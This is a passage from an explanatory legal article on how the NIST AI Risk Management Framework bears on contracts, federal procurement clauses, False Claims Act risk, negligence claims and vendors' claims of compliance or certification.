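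A bank could base that system on the AI RMF, but the regulator's instruction does not require it to. The suggested controls are examples, and banks do not have to set a separate limit for how much AI risk they will accept. Banking law still requires banks to operate safely, so a bank that lets a faulty AI agent send payments could be in serious trouble with its examiners for having poor controls, whether or not it had used the AI RMF.

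## Contracts, negligence claims and statements of compliance

If a company breaks a contractual promise to follow the AI RMF, the other party can claim damages for any loss. That party can also end the contract if the breach is serious enough or the contract allows it.

### Three ways to word the promise

A company's obligations under a contract that refers to the framework depend heavily on the verb the contract uses. Suppose an insurer buys an AI tool that estimates repair costs from photographs. Both sides know that the insurer will use it for damaged cars and flooded houses, but the supplier tests it only on cars. MEASURE 2.3, one of the framework's outcomes, calls for organisations to show how a system performs in conditions similar to those in which people will use it, which the supplier has not done for houses.

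| The supplier promised to | What the insurer could enforce | How the supplier could defend the missing flood tests |
|---|---|---|
| "consider" the AI RMF | Some evidence that the supplier looked at the framework | It considered MEASURE 2.3 and decided against the tests |
| "align with" the AI RMF | A way of managing risk that broadly resembles the framework | Its process matches overall, and NIST lets organisations choose among the outcomes |
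| "comply with" the AI RMF | Probably the outcomes in the Core, though a court would have to decide which ones and how fully | NIST wrote that the Core is not a checklist, so no single test is compulsory |

The insurer's case is weakest if the contract says "consider" and strongest if it says "comply with". Courts usually try to give a clause some meaning, so a judge probably wouldn't accept that "comply with the AI RMF" requires nothing. But the insurer could still lose, and it would spend a lot on lawyers. One sentence in the contract could have settled the question by requiring the supplier to test the tool on 2,000 past flood claims before launch and report its average error. The supplier would then have to run those tests whether or not the contract mentioned NIST.

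### Federal contracts

Agencies buy on standard terms, so federal procurement is a good place to look for clauses that name the AI RMF.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it name the AI RMF? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | In force | No |
| General Services Administration (GSA) draft clause, March 2026 | Superseded | Yes, to describe documentation |
| GSA draft clause, June 2026 | Superseded | Yes, to define roles |
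| GSA final clause | In effect since 19 October 2026 | GSA removed the role definitions that relied on it |
| Defence clause 252.204-7012 | In force | No, it names a NIST cybersecurity document |

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to include terms on privacy, data ownership and ongoing testing, among others, in their AI contracts. For high-impact AI, contracts must also ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21. A vendor of software that screens benefit applications may therefore be required by its contract, not by the AI RMF, to supply information for an agency's impact assessment.

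GSA, which runs contracts that many agencies buy through, came closer to imposing a duty. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to hand over existing documentation on request, including system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". Contractors would not have had to manage risk the way NIST suggests.

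In June, GSA used Appendix A of the AI RMF, which describes the people and organisations involved in AI, to help define four roles in the AI supply chain, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. For example, a company that configures a language model for a particular use would have been an "LLM System Integrator" (Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026)). The company's duties would have come from GSA's clause, and the framework would only have helped identify who owed them.

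GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which lets contracting officers depart from its usual regulations before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed the four role definitions. Prime contractors must instead pass the clause on to subcontractors that perform AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring tasks. The AI RMF's Appendix A uses these names for four of its groups of tasks, so GSA probably still borrows NIST's vocabulary. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes duties about government data, vetting subcontractors and reporting changes to a model, but no duty to follow the AI RMF. A contractor told that it must follow the framework can search its own contract for the framework's name, because an agency can add further terms.

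GSA's drafting also shows how much a qualifier matters. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that their AI followed principles on truthful and neutral answers. The June draft required them to "ensure" it. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that a contractor could then no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that no current language model can guarantee truthful answers. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" on accuracy. A single false answer could breach a duty to "ensure" accuracy, but under "reasonable efforts" the agency would have to show that the contractor did too little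 to prevent it. A promise to use "reasonable efforts to align with" the AI RMF would be weaker still, because both the effort and the target are vague.

### The cybersecurity precedent

The closest precedent for a binding NIST document is Special Publication 800-171, on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information in contractors' computer systems. NIST cannot make defence contractors follow it, but the Defense Department's contract clause 252.204-7012 requires those that hold such information to implement it. Contractors did not have to switch to the third revision when NIST published it in May 2024, because the department told its contracting officers to keep using the second.

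SP 800-171 is much easier to enforce than the AI RMF would be. Its second revision has 110 security requirements, and the Defense Department scores contractors on them. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it misses, and the lowest possible score is −203.

Contractors that misreport their scores can be sued under the False Claims Act. The act applies to anyone who knowingly submits false claims for government money, or makes false statements that matter to those claims. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share.

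In March 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, would pay $4.6 million to settle such allegations. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told it that the correct score was −142, but it did not update the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena. In September 2025, Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 over allegations that included reporting a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment. Both cases were settled, so no court ruled on whether the defendants had broken the act.

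MORSECORP's score of 104 was easy to compare with the consultant's −142. The AI RMF has no scoring system, so if a contractor told an agency that it "aligned with" the framework, the government would struggle to prove the statement false unless the contractor had done almost nothing. The government would have a much easier case against a contractor that falsely claimed to have had an outside assessment.

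AI vendors already worry about this kind of liability. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, objected that GSA's June draft exposed contractors to False Claims Act liability over the neutrality principles. It also pointed to a recent defence law that will limit which clauses the Pentagon can require in subcontracts for commercial products and services. Once the Pentagon publishes its list of permitted clauses, it could require a future AI RMF clause in those subcontracts only if the list included that clause.

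### Negligence

People can also sue a company for negligence without having a contract with it. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. The AI RMF could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, but it would not be conclusive.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. Forty other customers have already reported similar errors, but the chain has assigned nobody to read the reports. The injured customer could cite MANAGE 4.1, which calls for organisations to monitor systems after launch and evaluate input from users, to support the argument that a careful company reads its complaints. A jury might well reach that conclusion without the framework.

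The chain could lose even if it had worked through the whole framework, because a written monitoring plan doesn't help if nobody carries it out. It could also win without ever having heard of the AI RMF, if a pharmacist checked every answer about doses and a careful pharmacist could have missed the error. The customer would also have to prove that better care would have prevented the injury.

US courts take a similar approach to industry custom. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats following a custom as evidence of care and departing from it as evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned the crews about. The court held the tugs' owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

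In many states, breaking a safety statute can be negligence in itself. This rule doesn't apply to ignoring the AI RMF, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have relied on the AI RMF in a published decision to determine whether a defendant took reasonable care. A claimant may cite the framework in a complaint, but a complaint is only one side's argument. Lawyers who say courts will hold companies to the framework are still making a prediction. That prediction will look stronger if many companies adopt the framework, because a claimant could then argue that following it is normal practice.

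### "Compliant", "certified" and "requirements"

Strictly speaking, a company can't comply with the AI RMF, because the framework contains outcomes rather than requirements. A vendor that calls its product "NIST AI RMF compliant" could mean that it has achieved all 72 outcomes, only those it considers relevant, or just that it has consulted the framework.

"Certified" suggests that an independent body has checked compliance. NIST does not certify companies or products against the AI RMF. The AI RMF also states that naming a commercial product in the document does not imply endorsement.

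Unlike the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. ISO does not issue certificates, so an organisation hires a certification body, whose auditors check whether the organisation meets the requirements. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States, checks that the certification body is competent. Certificates usually last three years, with regular audits in between.

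Even an accredited certificate covers only the management system within a stated scope, which might be one office or one product line. It does not show that a particular model is safe or accurate.

A private "AI RMF certificate" shows only that the issuer thinks a company met the issuer's own criteria. Some certificates go to individuals who complete a training course, and these show nothing about their employer's products. A private assessment can still be thorough and useful, but a buyer needs to see the criteria and results to judge it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contractors to be able to rely on existing documents from their AI providers, and suggested ISO 27001 security certificates and SOC 2 audit reports. Both come from established audit systems, which the AI RMF lacks.

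Suppose a vendor of recruitment software has written evidence for 30 of the 72 subcategories, or about 42%. No rule determines whether this is enough to pass. The 30 might be all 19 in Govern and 11 in Map, which would mean the vendor had good policies but no evidence of testing. Another vendor could reach 30 with all 22 in Measure and eight in Manage. Both could call themselves "NIST AI RMF compliant", and a buyer couldn't tell from that label which subcategories each had evidence for.

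The first vendor could make a claim that a buyer can check:

> In September 2026, Example Assurance, an outside firm we paid, assessed version 4 of our CV-screening tool against AI RMF 1.0 (NIST AI 100-1). It found written evidence for 30 of the 72 subcategories: all 19 in Govern and 11 of the 18 in Map. It did not assess Measure or Manage. The full list and the assessor's report are available on request. NIST did not take part in or endorse this assessment.

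This wording sounds less impressive than "compliant", but it is much more useful to the buyer, who can ask for the report, see that it includes nothing about testing, and decide whether to require tests in the contract. If the vendor releases version 5 in January, the buyer will also know that the assessment covered an older version.

### When a false claim is unlawful

Using the AI RMF is voluntary, but a company that falsely claims to use it can face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decisions. Many states have similar laws, and a buyer that relied on a false claim may be able to sue for misrepresentation.

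The FTC has previously brought cases over allegedly false claims about taking part in voluntary programmes. One such programme was Privacy Shield, an optional scheme for US companies that received personal data from Europe. In 2018, ReadyTech, a California training company, settled FTC allegations that it had falsely claimed to be in the process of getting certified. It had begun an application in 2016 but never completed it.

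By the same reasoning, a vendor takes a serious legal risk if it invents an AI RMF assessment or claims that NIST has certified its product. The legal position is less clear if the vendor with 30 subcategories calls itself "compliant". That claim could be deceptive if its customers would reasonably understand it to mean that the vendor had addressed the whole framework or passed an independent test. Saying "We use the AI RMF as a guide" would be much safer, provided that the vendor does use it that way.

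### Is the framework mandatory in practice?

Some people accept that no law requires the AI RMF but argue that market pressure makes it mandatory in practice. Suppose a 40-person company sells AI software to banks. Its five largest customers, who provide 80% of its revenue, will not renew their contracts unless it aligns with the framework, and its insurer asks about the framework too. No regulator will fine the company for refusing, but it could be out of business within a year, which is worse than many legal penalties. Its managers may see little practical difference between commercial pressure and a legal duty.

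This argument is right about how the company will probably behave. A manager who budgets nothing for the AI RMF because it is "voluntary" would be making a mistake. Commercial pressure can also lead to a legal duty if the company signs a contract that requires alignment. Preparing can make sense even if customers haven't asked for it. The law firm Taft suggests in *Office of Management and Budget Release AI Procurement and Acquisition* that businesses hoping to sell AI to the government "may benefit" from assessing how they align with standards such as the AI RMF.

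However, the company owes its customers nothing under the framework until it signs a contract. It can instead offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, agree to specific tests, negotiate the wording, as GSA's contractors did with some success, or look for other customers. None of these options would exempt it from a statutory duty. A competitor that sells to small retailers may never face the same demand, even though the same laws apply to both companies.

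A company that wrongly believes the law already requires it to follow the AI RMF may see no harm in signing a contract that says it "will comply with" the framework. That mistake can be expensive, because the contract would create a duty that the company did not have before.
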